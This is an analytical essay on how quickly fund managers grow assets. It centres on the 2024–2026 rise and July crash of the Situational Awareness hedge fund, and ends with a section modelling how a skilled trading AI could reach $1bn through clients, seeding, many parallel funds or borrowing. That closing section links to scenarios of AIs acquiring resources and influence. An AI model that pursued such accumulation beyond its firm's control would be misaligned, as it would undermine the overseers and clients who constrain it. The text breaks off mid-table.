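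DoubleLine's growth depended even more on inflows. Its flagship fund returned about 12% in the year to August 2011, according to Bloomberg. If the $10bn had arrived evenly over 16 months, the average dollar would have been invested for eight months and earned about 8%. Gains would then account for about $0.7bn of the total, or 7%.

In the next table, a dash means no reliable figure is available. The $3.2bn for ARK is Lynch's figure for the start of 2020. Lynch gives it for ARKK alone, but it probably covers all of ARK's ETFs, because later figures in the same series reach twice ARKK's peak.

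| Manager and start | Starting assets | After 1 year | After about 3 years | After about 5 years | Returns | Share of growth from net inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel, 1990 | $4.6m | – | – | – | 43% in 1991, 40% in 1992 | – |
| Scion, 2000 | just over $1m | – | – | $600m (4 years) | 167% over 4 years | 74% to 96% |
| High-Flyer, 2015 | – | – | – | $1.4bn (4 years) | – | about half in early 2021 |
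| ARK, 2014 | – | – | $116m (ARKK) | $3.2bn (all ETFs) | ARKK: 87% in 2017, 36% in 2019, 153% in 2020 | about 70% (ARKK, to mid-2021) |
| DoubleLine, 2010 | almost nothing | $5.9bn | $34bn (2 years) | about $60bn | 12% in the year to August 2011 | about 93% (flagship, first 16 months) |

Growth rates are easier to compare than sizes, because the managers started from such different points.

| Manager | Period | Assets | Growth per year |
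|---|---|---|---|
| Scion | End of 2000 to end of 2004 | $1.1m to $600m | 4.8 times |
| High-Flyer | 2019 to 2021 | 10bn to 100bn yuan | 3.2 times |
| ARKK | Mid-2017 to June 2021 | $116m to $25.5bn | 3.9 times |
| ARK, whole firm | February 2020 to February 2021 | $12bn to $80bn | 6.7 times |
| DoubleLine's flagship | June 2010 to August 2011 | $1bn to $10bn | 7 times |

All of these managers grew faster than the 2.1 times a year that the academic studies imply for a young hedge fund with top-decile returns. ARK and DoubleLine did so when they already managed billions, a size at which growth is usually slower. Scion grew so fast in large part because it started very small. For example, a single $5m investment makes a $1m fund six times as large.

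### The ordinary new fund

Most new funds stay small, and many close before they have the three-year record that some allocators want.

ISS Market Intelligence's *Run Fund Run!* found that 25% of funds sold to the public in Europe and launched between 2010 and September 2023 reached $100m within a year. Only about 15% of actively managed funds reached it later. Many of the faster funds presumably came from large companies that already had a sales force and clients.

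ISS Market Intelligence also looked for a jump in years three to five, when funds become old enough for many gatekeepers to recommend, and found no significant one. This may be compatible with the surge of money that Del Guercio and Tkac measured in funds whose first Morningstar rating was five stars. Only a tenth of funds get five stars, so a large effect on them could easily disappear in the average. Reaching the three-year mark probably helps a fund with excellent returns a lot and does little for the rest.

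Hedge funds have a harder time. In March 2012, the Eurekahedge database held 10,482 of them, active and defunct, which had opened with an average of $26m.

| Size | Share of hedge funds that reached it | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 21.2% | 16 months |
| $500m | 7.8% | about 40 months |
| $1bn | 3.7% | 55 months |

The times cover only funds that reached each size, and some of those had famous founders. Scion and High-Flyer still look much less unusual here than in the table of growth rates. Scion took about 50 months to reach $600m and High-Flyer took about four years to pass $1.4bn, both close to the averages for funds that got that large. Burry's achievement was to reach $600m from $1m, when an ordinary fund starts with $25m.

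Very young firms are smaller still. None of the self-described start-ups in a 2018 AIMA survey had more than $70m. The average manager in AIMA's 2026 survey ran $233.7m, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Emerging Hedge Funds Finding Their Footing Earlier*, but that sample includes firms of up to $1bn that had already survived for years.

Financial Planning's *What does it take for a new hedge fund to survive?* reports that Goldman Sachs looked at 468 US hedge funds that had used it as a prime broker since 2009 and found that almost half had closed, most of them within three years of opening. So about a quarter of the funds closed before they had a three-year record. The true share is probably higher, because some of the others were still young when Goldman counted, and its sample left out funds too small to interest a large bank.

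Returns clearly matter for survival. The funds still open had averaged about 8% a year, and the closed ones 1.7%. Size also matters, though less consistently. Funds that started with $250m to $500m had a 62% chance of surviving, compared with 54% for those that started with $500m to $1bn. There is no obvious reason for the larger funds to do worse, so the gap is probably due to chance in a small group. TCU Neeley School of Business' *The Economics Behind Successful Hedge Funds* puts the average life of a hedge fund at less than five years.

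### Choosing the famous survivors

People still write about Citadel, Scion, High-Flyer, ARK and DoubleLine because they grew. They rarely write about a manager who made 40% a year for two years on $3m, failed to attract investors and took a job at a bank. HFR estimated that 479 hedge funds opened in 2024 (deBoer-Jones, *The Volatility Paradox*). At about that pace, some 12,000 would have opened since Burry started Scion, so these few successes are almost no guide to what a talented newcomer should expect.

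The same bias helps in estimating an upper limit on growth. If the search found the fastest growth that anyone noticed, most other managers must have grown more slowly. An unknown manager would have to grow far faster than Scion or High-Flyer did to raise $10bn from private investors within a year.

It isn't a hard limit, though. Burry and Liang both turned money away, so their growth understates what investors were offering. Some fast growers may also have avoided publicity, since a private fund doesn't have to disclose its size to the press. Market conditions also affected how much all of these managers could raise. In 2021, when technology shares were in fashion, ARK's funds took in an estimated $20.6bn, according to Morningstar's *15 ETFs That Have Destroyed the Most Wealth Over the Past Decade*. In a stronger boom, a manager with a better story could probably beat every rate in the table.

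## Situational Awareness: the fastest recent case

Situational Awareness, a San Francisco hedge fund, had a better story and a stronger boom. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded the firm in September 2024, in his early 20s, after about a year as a researcher at OpenAI. He had never managed a fund. By June 2026 the firm reportedly managed more than $20bn, and at the end of July it nearly collapsed.

### From an essay to $20bn

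OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, though he blames a memo he wrote about the company's poor security. That June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would soon match human intelligence and that most investors had hardly noticed. The fund acts on this view by buying shares in chipmakers, data centre companies and power producers, and betting against businesses that AI may harm.

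He was evidently planning a firm before the essay came out. kiankyars (2026), an online author who compiled the firm's regulatory filings, found that its legal entity dates from May 6, 2024. The fund took its first money on November 1 and initially raised $225m, according to the newsletter Moontower. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

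In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model, and AI shares fell sharply. The fund lost money but bought more shares, and it ended the first half of the year up 47% after fees. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) put the fund's assets at more than $1.5bn that October.

Its gains then accelerated. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports that the fund returned about 200% in 2025, 270% in the first five months of 2026 and more than 1,000% since launch. By the end of June it was up 439% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness seeks fresh capital after tech sell-off* (2026), which implies a gain of about 46% in June alone (5.39 ÷ 3.70 = 1.46).

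Some of the profit came from shares in Anthropic, a private AI developer. The fund bought them in February 2025, at a valuation of $61.5bn, and by July 2026 the valuation was near $1tn. In June the stake made up about a fifth of the portfolio.

### Borrowed money and the July crisis

The fund also borrowed about $3 for every $1 of its own capital, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. With $4 of shares for each $1 of capital, a fund earns 40% before interest and fees when its shares rise 10%. If the loan stayed fixed, the shares would have to rise only 67.5% to produce a 270% gain.

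Borrowing multiplies a fund's average return above cash and its volatility by the same factor, so it leaves the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged. A gain of 1,000% made with borrowed money is therefore no better evidence of skill than the much smaller gain the same shares would have earned without borrowing. The evidence was also limited because the record at the end of May covered only 19 months and depended on a single theme.

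Banks that lend against shares require the borrower's own capital to stay above a minimum percentage of the portfolio. If it falls below that, they issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. Suppose a fund with $10bn of capital borrows $20bn to hold $30bn of shares, and its banks set the minimum at 25%. If the shares fall 15%, the portfolio shrinks to $25.5bn and the capital to $5.5bn, or 22%. Without new cash, the fund has to sell $3.5bn of shares to get back to 25%, and those sales can lower prices enough to cause another margin call.

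In mid-July, cheap Chinese models unsettled investors in AI shares again. Situational Awareness had ended June with $5.7bn in SanDisk and $5.6bn in Micron, two makers of memory chips. SanDisk fell 47% in July and Micron fell 29%. Late in the month, shares in software companies the fund had bet against rose, so its hedges lost money too. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against the same shares, expecting it to have to sell.

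Aschenbrenner had invited his investors to add money from August 1, but the banks that had lent to the fund would not wait. On July 29 he offered part of the fund's Anthropic stake at a 20% discount to a few firms that already held Anthropic shares, and gave them 12 hours to decide. Early the next morning he instead sold most of the fund's public shares to Citadel, at about 10% below market prices, and used the cash to repay the banks. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters put the July loss at 67% and the public portfolio at $16bn.

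The fund missed much of the recovery that followed. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, one of the fund's main holdings, rose 47% over five trading sessions in early August, while SanDisk rose 33%. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat for July before buying Situational's book and finished the month up 5.9%.

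TBPN Digest (2025) reported that the fund's investors had committed their capital for years, but it did not give the exact terms. If the lock-up worked as described, investor withdrawals could not have caused the crisis. The lock-up bound only investors, though, and the banks could still demand cash within days. The lock-up probably helped more afterwards, when the fund held mostly private stakes that it could not have sold quickly to repay departing investors.

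### What the size figures count

Published figures for the fund's size in 2026 range from $1.76bn to $45bn, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.76bn | March 2026 | Money that investors had put into the main US fund |
| $9.3bn | Filing of March 2026 | Gross assets, including those bought with borrowed money |
| $13.7bn | End of March 2026 | US-listed shares ($3.9bn) and options ($9.8bn) |
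| Over $20bn | June 2026 | Assets under management, probably net |
| $20.3bn | End of June 2026 | US-listed holdings |
| $45bn | Early July 2026 | Described as capital, but probably includes borrowed money |
| $10bn to $15bn | After the crisis | Net assets |

The $9.3bn comes from the firm's registration form, where US rules require it to report gross assets. The figure is probably from the end of 2025, when the fund's own capital was much smaller.

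The $13.7bn comes from a Form 13F, a quarterly list of US-listed holdings that large managers have to publish. The form leaves out foreign shares, private stakes, short positions, cash and debts. It also makes options look very large because managers report them at the full value of the shares they cover, according to Arkolith, a site that tracks these filings. An option on $100m of shares might cost $10m but appears as $100m. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows $9.8bn of options in the March 2026 report. In March 2025 the fund reported $460m of options to buy Intel shares, about twice what it had raised at launch, but it had presumably paid only a fraction of the $460m for them.

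The form also adds bets on falling prices to the total. The largest holding in the June 2025 report, at $570m, was an option that would gain if semiconductor shares fell. A fund could double its reported holdings by hedging them, even though hedging would reduce its risk.

Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* gives the June 2026 total as $20.3bn. Its closeness to the "more than $20bn" of assets under management reported in the press that month is a coincidence. The press figure includes Anthropic and the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, which are not on the form, and is presumably net of debts.

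The $45bn probably includes borrowed money, although Roytburg calls it capital. If the fund had $20bn at the end of May, June's 46% gain would have raised this to about $29bn, and investors would have had to add about $16bn in a single month for the fund to have $45bn of its own. A 67% loss on $29bn would leave about $9.6bn, close to the $10bn that Roytburg and several later reports give. The Next Web, however, says the fund had about $15bn after the crisis, which is what a 67% loss would leave of $45bn.

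The borrowing ratio is doubtful too. A fund that owns $4 of shares for each $1 of capital loses everything if the shares fall 25%, and this fund's two largest US holdings fell by more than that. The ratio of $3 borrowed per $1 of capital may have applied only to part of the portfolio, or to an earlier date.

### How much of the $20bn came from investors?

The returns give a first estimate of how much investors put in, assuming that the fund had $20bn of net assets at the end of May 2026, that nobody withdrew money and that nobody added any in 2026. If all the money had arrived at the end of 2025, it would have grown 3.7-fold (a gain of 270%), so investors would have put in $20bn ÷ 3.7, or $5.4bn. If it had all arrived at launch, it would have grown 11-fold (a gain of 1,000%), so they would have put in $20bn ÷ 11, or $1.8bn.

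Private funds must tell the SEC how much they have sold to investors, so the $5.4bn estimate can be checked. The main US fund had sold $998m to 65 investors by September 8, 2025, and $1,762m to 93 investors by March 10, 2026, according to kiankyars. These figures rule out the estimate unless the firm's offshore fund took in billions. The offshore fund had reported only $24m of sales in December 2024, and investors outside the US owned 14% of the total in early 2026.

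The $1.8bn, which looks close to the reported sales, assumes that all the money was there from the start, but the fund opened with only $225m. The next table instead assumes that the rest of the first $998m arrived in mid-2025 and the remaining $764m at the end of the year.

| Assumed arrival | Amount | Growth to end of May 2026 | Value at end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $225m | 11 times | $2.5bn |
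| Middle of 2025 | $773m | 7.5 times | $5.8bn |
| End of 2025 | $764m | 3.7 times | $2.8bn |
| Total | $1,762m | | $11.1bn |

The reported sales explain only about $11bn of the $20bn. Moving each payment to the earliest date the filings allow raises the total to roughly $17bn, and the offshore fund could add another billion or two. That still falls short, so either the $20bn includes something other than net assets, or investors added a lot of money in the spring of 2026.

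To fill the whole $9bn gap, investors would have had to add about $9bn at the end of May, or about $5bn in mid-March if the fund grew steadily from then on. The total they had put in would then be between about $6bn and $11bn. If they added nothing, it would be about $2bn.

One investor's results suggest that the fund did take in some outside money in 2026. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that, after the July losses, the trading firm Jane Street described its stake in the fund as flat for the year. The fund itself was still up about 80%. If "flat" means that Jane Street made no profit on the stake in 2026, it must have bought more at a high price. For example, adding one and a half times its January stake at the start of June would have cancelled almost all of its gain. The sums are private, but Jane Street can invest billions.

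The figures for 2025 are much more certain. When the fund had about $1.5bn, investors had contributed roughly $1bn of it, so about two-thirds of its assets were new money. By June 2026, new money made up somewhere between a tenth and just over half of its assets.

Even the lower share understates what investors contributed, because their money also earned the returns. Without new money after the launch, the initial $225m would have grown to $2.5bn by the end of May. The other $17.5bn came from later deposits and the gains on them.

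### Why investors said yes

Investors committed the first $225m before the fund had any returns, on the strength of the essay and Aschenbrenner's personal connections. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked at a hedge fund, as director of research.

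The essay partly substituted for a track record because it set out in detail what Aschenbrenner expected to happen, and investors could compare this with events before the fund had a long history. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who put in his own money and now advises the firm, told Goldman that buying during the DeepSeek sell-off had cemented Aschenbrenner's credibility. The fund was then only three months old, far too young for its returns to show skill, but an investor who knew why it had bought could at least judge the reasoning.

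Goldman Sachs, the fund's first lender, featured it at a conference for emerging managers in March 2025, when it had about four months of returns. Morgan Stanley turned the fund away at launch, partly because Aschenbrenner had little experience, but was preparing to take him on when the crisis came.

The fund's investors could also decide quickly. According to Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil*, much of the backing came from wealthy individuals and family offices around San Francisco rather than pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Some endowments and other institutions invested too. The firm's controls would have concerned many large allocators. It reported only eight employees as late as June 2026, and its first audit covered the 14 months to the end of 2025, so everyone who invested in 2025 did so without audited accounts.

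The first 65 investors had put in an average of $15m each. Later investments were larger. The next $764m increased the number of investors by only 28, although some of it probably came from existing clients. The fund's minimum was $5m, but a separate vehicle with its name raised $25m from 32 people in late 2024, about $780,000 each.

The boom in AI shares helped the fund raise money by producing most of its returns and making investors want more exposure to AI. The fund's fame may also have raised the prices of what it owned. In May 2026, shares in T1 Energy, a renewable energy manufacturer, rose more than 20% in a day after investors learned that the fund had bought some. By then, a trading platform had begun letting its users copy the fund's disclosed holdings.

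We can't separate the effects of the essay, the founder's connections and the returns, because the same people were exposed to all three. The fund raised its launch money before it had any returns, so the essay and the connections were evidently enough to bring in a couple of hundred million dollars. It is harder to imagine the fund attracting the billions that may have arrived in 2026 without its 200% gain in 2025.

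The fund lost 67% in one month, yet within days of the sale to Citadel, technology investors were asking to put money in. The fund told them it wasn't accepting any. The investors may still have believed in the essay's forecasts, or wanted a share of the fund's stake in Anthropic, which few people could invest in directly.

### How much of the growth lasted

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Together, these returns imply that an investment made at the start of the year had grown to about 5.39 times its value by the end of June (1.885 ÷ 0.35), so an investor's result depended almost entirely on when they joined.

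| Date of investment | Approximate result by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | +460% |
| End of June 2025 | +280% |
| Start of 2026 | +88.5% |
| Start of June 2026 | −49% |
| Start of July 2026 | −65% |

If investors put in only the $1.76bn shown in the filings, the roughly $10bn that remained would be nearly six times their money. If they also added $9bn at the end of May, they would have put in almost $11bn and made a small loss as a group. As at ARK, the fund's published return could be excellent despite the investors' loss.

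The best measure of speed in this case is the roughly $1bn that a manager with no investment record raised from outsiders in ten months. DoubleLine took in almost six times as much in its first year, but it had a famous manager and sold its funds to the public. Situational Awareness stood out for how fast its total assets grew, from $225m to $20bn in 19 months, and much of that growth came from borrowing to buy shares in a boom. A manager who earned steadier returns without borrowing might attract money just as quickly but would have far smaller total assets after 19 months.

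The remaining money was also less secure than it looked. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) puts the fund at more than $10bn in November, with an estimated $5bn of it in Anthropic, so up to half of its value depended on one company. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending. In August the SEC subpoenaed several banks about the fund's trading, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026), although such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund did anything wrong.

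The fund resumed trading public shares in September. By the end of that month it held more than $440m of SharonAI, a small Australian data centre company whose shares then fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). If it kept the whole stake, it lost about $255m, or 2.5% of its assets.

By November, Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again and considering raising more outside money in 2027. The firm had grown to about 30 people and was looking for a chief risk officer. This time, potential investors will have about two years of returns to examine, including a month in which the fund lost two-thirds of its value.

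## What these speeds imply for an AI with real trading skill

Writers on AI have long expected that a very capable system could grow rich. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists economic productivity among the abilities that could let such a system buy influence, services and computer hardware. In the story that opens Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), an AI earns its first money from small online jobs and later earns much more from films. Neither book estimates how long a trading record would take to attract outside investors.

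Unlike customers who pay for finished work, investors hand over their money before they know whether that was wise. The funds that AI already runs give some idea of how long it takes to persuade investors to do this.

### Funds that AI already runs

Most investment firms still don't let AI make the final investment decision. The consultant Mercer surveyed 131 managers and found that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, while another 27% were testing it. But according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026), very little of this AI chose portfolios or carried out trades.

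Numerai, a San Francisco firm that Richard Craib founded in 2015, uses thousands of outside models to predict which stocks will do well and combines the predictions into a single portfolio. Contributors stake cryptocurrency on their predictions. According to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026), AI agents can now do the research, submit predictions and stake money by themselves.

The fund's record starts in September 2019. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund Numerai secures $500m JPMorgan allocation*, the fund lost 17% in 2023, its first losing year. In 2024 it gained 25.45% after fees, and Numerai reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for that year. That ratio is based on the whole return. The usual calculation first subtracts the return on cash, which earned about 5% in 2024, and gives about 2.2.

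In August 2025 JPMorgan's asset management arm committed up to $500m. By then the fund had been trading for almost six years, and its best year had ended eight months earlier.

| Date | Numerai's assets |
|---|---|
| About August 2022 | $60m |
| August 2025 | $450m |
| End of 2025 | $560m |
| July 2026 | $700m |
| December 2, 2026 | over $900m |

The figures for the end of 2025 and July 2026 come from a company statement in The Defiant, and the latest comes from Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Most of the growth came from new money from investors. Assets rose 7.5-fold in the three years to August 2025, but the fund's combined return for 2023 and 2024 was only about 4%. Over the following year or so, assets rose by at least $360m from the $540m the fund had in December 2025, while even a repeat of its best year would have added only about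 $137m.

JPMorgan's money also seems to have arrived more slowly than expected. When JPMorgan made the commitment, Bloomberg reported that Numerai would have nearly $1bn within a year, but it was about $300m short the following July. If Numerai reaches $1bn in early 2027, it will have taken more than seven years, compared with an average of 55 months for the hedge funds that reached that size. Numerai plans to stop accepting new investors at $1bn.

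Bridgewater's AI-run fund, AIA Macro, started trading on July 1, 2024 with almost $2bn from more than half a dozen clients, as Basak (2024) reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*. The firm had begun testing the strategy in late 2023 with about $100m from its main fund. The test had lasted well under a year, ordinarily far too short a record to convince most institutions, so the clients were presumably relying on Bridgewater's 50-year history and on its staff, who still handled risk, data and trade execution. Even so, investors often asked, "How do you prevent the machine from getting out of control?"

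The fund gained 11% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and another 16.4% by September 29, 2026 (Hedgeweek, *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*, 2026). It gained nearly 8% in the third quarter, when Situational Awareness lost 65%. It has averaged 13.2% a year since late 2023.

Assets have grown more slowly since the launch. *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026) put them at about $4.5bn in mid-2026. Returns alone would have turned the original $2bn into about $2.5bn by then, so clients must have added roughly $2bn in two years. Fortune reported in January that the fund had raised more than $5bn. Either some clients have withdrawn money since, or that figure included commitments not yet paid in.

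Several newer firms will soon learn how investors respond to an AI without such a parent. Poesis, a California firm with ten employees, has run an AI strategy with its founders' money since August 2026 and plans to accept outside money in early 2027. AI agents do the research and propose trades, but people approve each one, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). The strategy holds 80 to 100 stocks for about three years each, so it will have replaced only about 15 of them by the time it opens to outsiders. Investors will have to judge it mostly by its founders, who were a portfolio manager at Capital Group, a large mutual fund company, and the head of machine learning at Goldman Sachs.

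Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund, lets AI handle every trade. According to *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026), it reports a Sharpe ratio above 3 and is opening to investors. A fund with a ratio of 3 needs about 20 months of live returns to stand out from the luckiest of a thousand unskilled managers.

AI can also make the wait for investors much cheaper. Brian Kelly runs Bracket22 with four AI agents and no other staff, and trades only his own money. He told CNBC that the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5m for his previous fund. A manager who charged average fees could cover $40,000 with less than $3m of assets, whereas small firms told AIMA they needed $57m to break even. An AI-run firm could therefore survive for years on a small stake while it built a record, although clients would probably insist on an auditor, an administrator and some human staff.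 华尔街见闻's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金* notes that Kelly has published no returns, so the only evidence so far is that the agents cost less.

Allocators don't seem to give a manager much credit for using AI. In AIMA's 2026 survey with Marex, only 8% of the 50 allocators expected managers to use it. Another 58% wanted managers to use it where it helped but did not consider it a deal-breaker, and 34% said they judged funds on things like pedigree. But the question was about AI tools, not funds in which AI makes the decisions, and respondents had no option to say that AI would put them off. The survey gives no reason to expect allocators to commit capital faster to an AI than to a person, and they might well do so more slowly.

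### From $10m to $1bn

Suppose an AI with real skill starts with $10m that belongs to the firm running it. How long will it take to have $1bn under management? Without outside money, the answer is

*years = ln(100) ÷ ln(1 + yearly return)*

This gives 11.4 years at 50% a year and 6.6 years at 100%. The next table compares these times with three ways of raising outside money. In all three, the AI trades alone for the first year to build a record.

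- On the ordinary path, investors then add new money each year equal to 75% of the fund's assets at the start of the year. This is the central estimate for a young fund with top-decile returns.
- On the seeded path, a seeder adds $100m at the end of the first year and leaves it in the fund. Other investors then add 75% a year, as on the ordinary path.
- On the record-speed path, investors add $100m a month from the start of the second year. This is about the rate at which Situational Awareness raised its first $1bn.

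| Yearly return after fees | No outside money | Ordinary | Seeded | Record speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.3 years | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 11.4 years | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 years | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 200% | 4.2 years | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 400% | 2.9 years | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 900% | 2.0 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Outside money helps a very good manager far more than an exceptional one. At a 20% annual return, raising it along the ordinary path saves almost 18 years. At 100% it saves less than two years, and at 400% about two months, which is less time than most allocators take to decide.

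If we ignore time savings of less than six months, outside money stops mattering at returns of about 210% a year on the ordinary path, 600% on the seeded path and 1,100% on the record-speed path. These thresholds are far above anything a large fund has sustained. Medallion reportedly averaged 66% a year before fees, and at that rate $10m would take nine years to grow to $1bn. A strategy returning 200% on $1bn would also have to make $2bn of profit a year, so trading costs would probably slow its growth before it reached that scale.

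On the ordinary path, funds with the highest returns attract far more capital than those with the lowest. A return of 20% would not put a fund in the top tenth in most years, so it would probably bring inflows of less than 75%. Returns of 200% would probably attract much more, as they did for Situational Awareness. Seeding is also unlikely for an AI that nobody has heard of, because seeders mostly back people with impressive careers.

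A manager who earned 50% a year would take 5.7 years longer to reach $1bn without outside capital if they started with $1m instead of $10m.

### Money managed and money owned

A manager who reaches $1bn without outside capital owns all of it, but one who gets there with clients owns only a small part, so the table's figures for the two aren't directly comparable. The next table shows what the original $10m has grown to when the fund passes $1bn, excluding any fees the manager has earned.

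| Path | Owned at a 50% return | Owned at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| No outside money | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Ordinary | $122m | $292m |
| Seeded | $44m | $86m |
| Record speed | $20m | $31m |

The manager owns a smaller share of the fund when clients arrive faster. On the record-speed path at a 50% return, clients own 98% of the $1bn.

The manager does earn fees on it. The managers in AIMA's survey charged an average of 1.43% of assets and 16.24% of profits. On $1bn, the management fee is $14.3m a year. If the performance fee is charged on profits after the management fee, the manager's income before the firm's running costs is as follows.

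| Gain before fees | Performance fee | Total fees | Profit for an owner of $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $14.3m | $0 |
| 20% | $30.2m | $44.5m | $200m |
| 50% | $78.9m | $93.2m | $500m |
| 100% | $160.1m | $174.4m | $1,000m |

In a good year, managing $1bn for clients is therefore worth about as much as owning $170m to $220m outright.

Fees can still make a manager rich much sooner than compounding alone. After 1.7 years on the record-speed path, a firm whose strategy earns 50% before fees owns $20m and collects $93m a year in fees. If it reinvests all of that at 50%, it will own $1bn after another 4.3 years, or six years in total, compared with 11.4 years without clients. This calculation holds client money at $1bn, ignores taxes and costs, and assumes that the strategy can still earn 50% once the firm manages $2bn in total.

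The owners could also sell part of the firm instead of waiting for fees. In November 2025, Numerai raised $30m from investors, led by university endowments, at a valuation of $500m (Numerai, 2025). It was managing only a little more than $500m for clients. At its standard fees of 1% and 20%, a year as good as 2024 would have brought in about $40m, so the valuation was roughly 13 times the fees from a very good year. The company can spend the money it raised on computers or staff, which it cannot do with the money in the fund.

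Clients limit what a manager can do with their money. A mandate, the agreement that governs how the manager invests, can restrict what the AI buys, how much it borrows and how large any one position gets. A custodian bank or prime broker holds the securities and normally sends cash only to approved accounts. Clients can also withdraw their money. An AI that tried to spend client money on data centres for its own use would break the mandate, and its firm would be committing fraud.

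Some crypto managers use software to enforce this division. Clients of AYC Fund, a tiny firm in Seoul, keep their coins in their own accounts at an exchange and give the firm a digital key that lets it trade but not withdraw, according to YesPress' *The Crypto Fund That Can't Touch Your Coins* (2026). A manager with such a key could still lose clients' money through bad trades.

Managing money brings some influence. Managers often vote on behalf of the shares they hold, and companies that need capital will talk to them. But clients can end this influence by withdrawing their money. The AI can't legally own anything, so the fees go to the firm that runs it, and the firm's owners decide how to spend them.

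### An AI inside an established firm

Past evidence suggests that raising $1bn in a year would be exceptional for an unknown manager who relied on private investors. An AI might raise money faster than this in several ways.

An AI with real trading skill could start inside a firm that investors already trust. Bridgewater's AI had almost $2bn from clients within about eight months of its first live test. The firm manages about $102bn, so with its clients' agreement it could in principle move tens of billions more to the AI without finding new investors. The speed at which new managers raise money therefore doesn't limit the total amount an AI can trade.

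But established firms have moved much more slowly than they could have. AIA Macro still has less than 5% of Bridgewater's assets after more than two years, despite good returns. Other firms in Mercer's survey had hardly begun to let AI trade. They may be right to be cautious, because a firm that puts its reputation behind an AI can lose clients in its other funds if the AI does badly.

The established firm also keeps control. It can replace the AI with another model, overrule its trades or shrink its share of the money overnight. An AI in this position has more money to trade than an independent one but less say over how to use it, and the fees go to the established firm.

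### Many funds at once

A human manager can run only a few funds well, but a firm could run a thousand copies of an AI. Could the firm open 20 funds and raise money for all of them at once?

If inflows are proportional to assets, splitting the money doesn't attract more capital, because ten funds with $1m each, growing at the same rate, attract as much in total as one fund with $10m. Each small fund would also take longer to reach the sizes that allocators require.

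This rule doesn't hold for very small funds. If each of the ten funds attracted one $5m investor, their total would rise from $10m to $60m, while one such investor would bring the single fund only to $15m. Splitting could therefore help at the start, when family offices and wealthy individuals are the likely clients.

Running ten funds would help less once allocators looked into who was making the decisions. If all ten use the same model, their returns will tend to rise and fall together, and an allocator who already owns one has little reason to buy another. Anyone who learned that the firm ran ten funds would want to see all ten records. And if the funds trade the same stocks, they share capacity.

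The pool of money for small firms is also limited. Hedge fund firms managing less than $1bn had a combined net inflow of $2.4bn in the first nine months of 2026. Twenty new funds raising $100m each in that time would have needed $2bn, equal to more than four-fifths of that inflow. They could have raised it only by taking money from rivals or by persuading investors to put more into small funds.

An AI company could avoid these problems by selling its research to firms that already have clients. KelAI, a New York start-up, has raised $5m to automate investment research, and an institutional investor already uses its trading signals, according to AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026). One system could influence many firms' trades without a track record as a manager. But the company would presumably earn a smaller share of the profit, and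 each customer could ignore the system's advice.

### Borrowing

Lenders can increase the money an AI controls much faster than investors can. Goldman Sachs (2026) reports that its hedge fund clients' gross borrowing ratio rose for a third year in a row, to a record at the end of 2025. Numerai held $1.22bn of US-listed securities in mid-2026, according to Blarkad's *Numerai GP LLC*. The firm had about $700m of assets at the time, so it held about $1.75 of these securities for every $1 of capital, before counting any foreign shares or bets on falling prices.

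For a manager with a high Sharpe ratio, borrowing can matter more than clients do. If *L* is the value of positions per $1 of capital, *S* is the Sharpe ratio and *s* is the volatility without borrowing, the typical long-run growth rate above cash, compounded continuously, is approximately

*growth = L × S × s − (L × s)² ÷ 2*

The second term is needed because large swings reduce compound growth. A fund that loses 50% and then gains 50% is down 25%. The next table uses a Sharpe ratio of 2, a volatility of 10%, and an interest rate of zero on both cash and loans.

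| Positions per $1 of capital | Typical yearly growth | Years from $10m to $1bn | Fall that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 22% | 23.6 | 100% |
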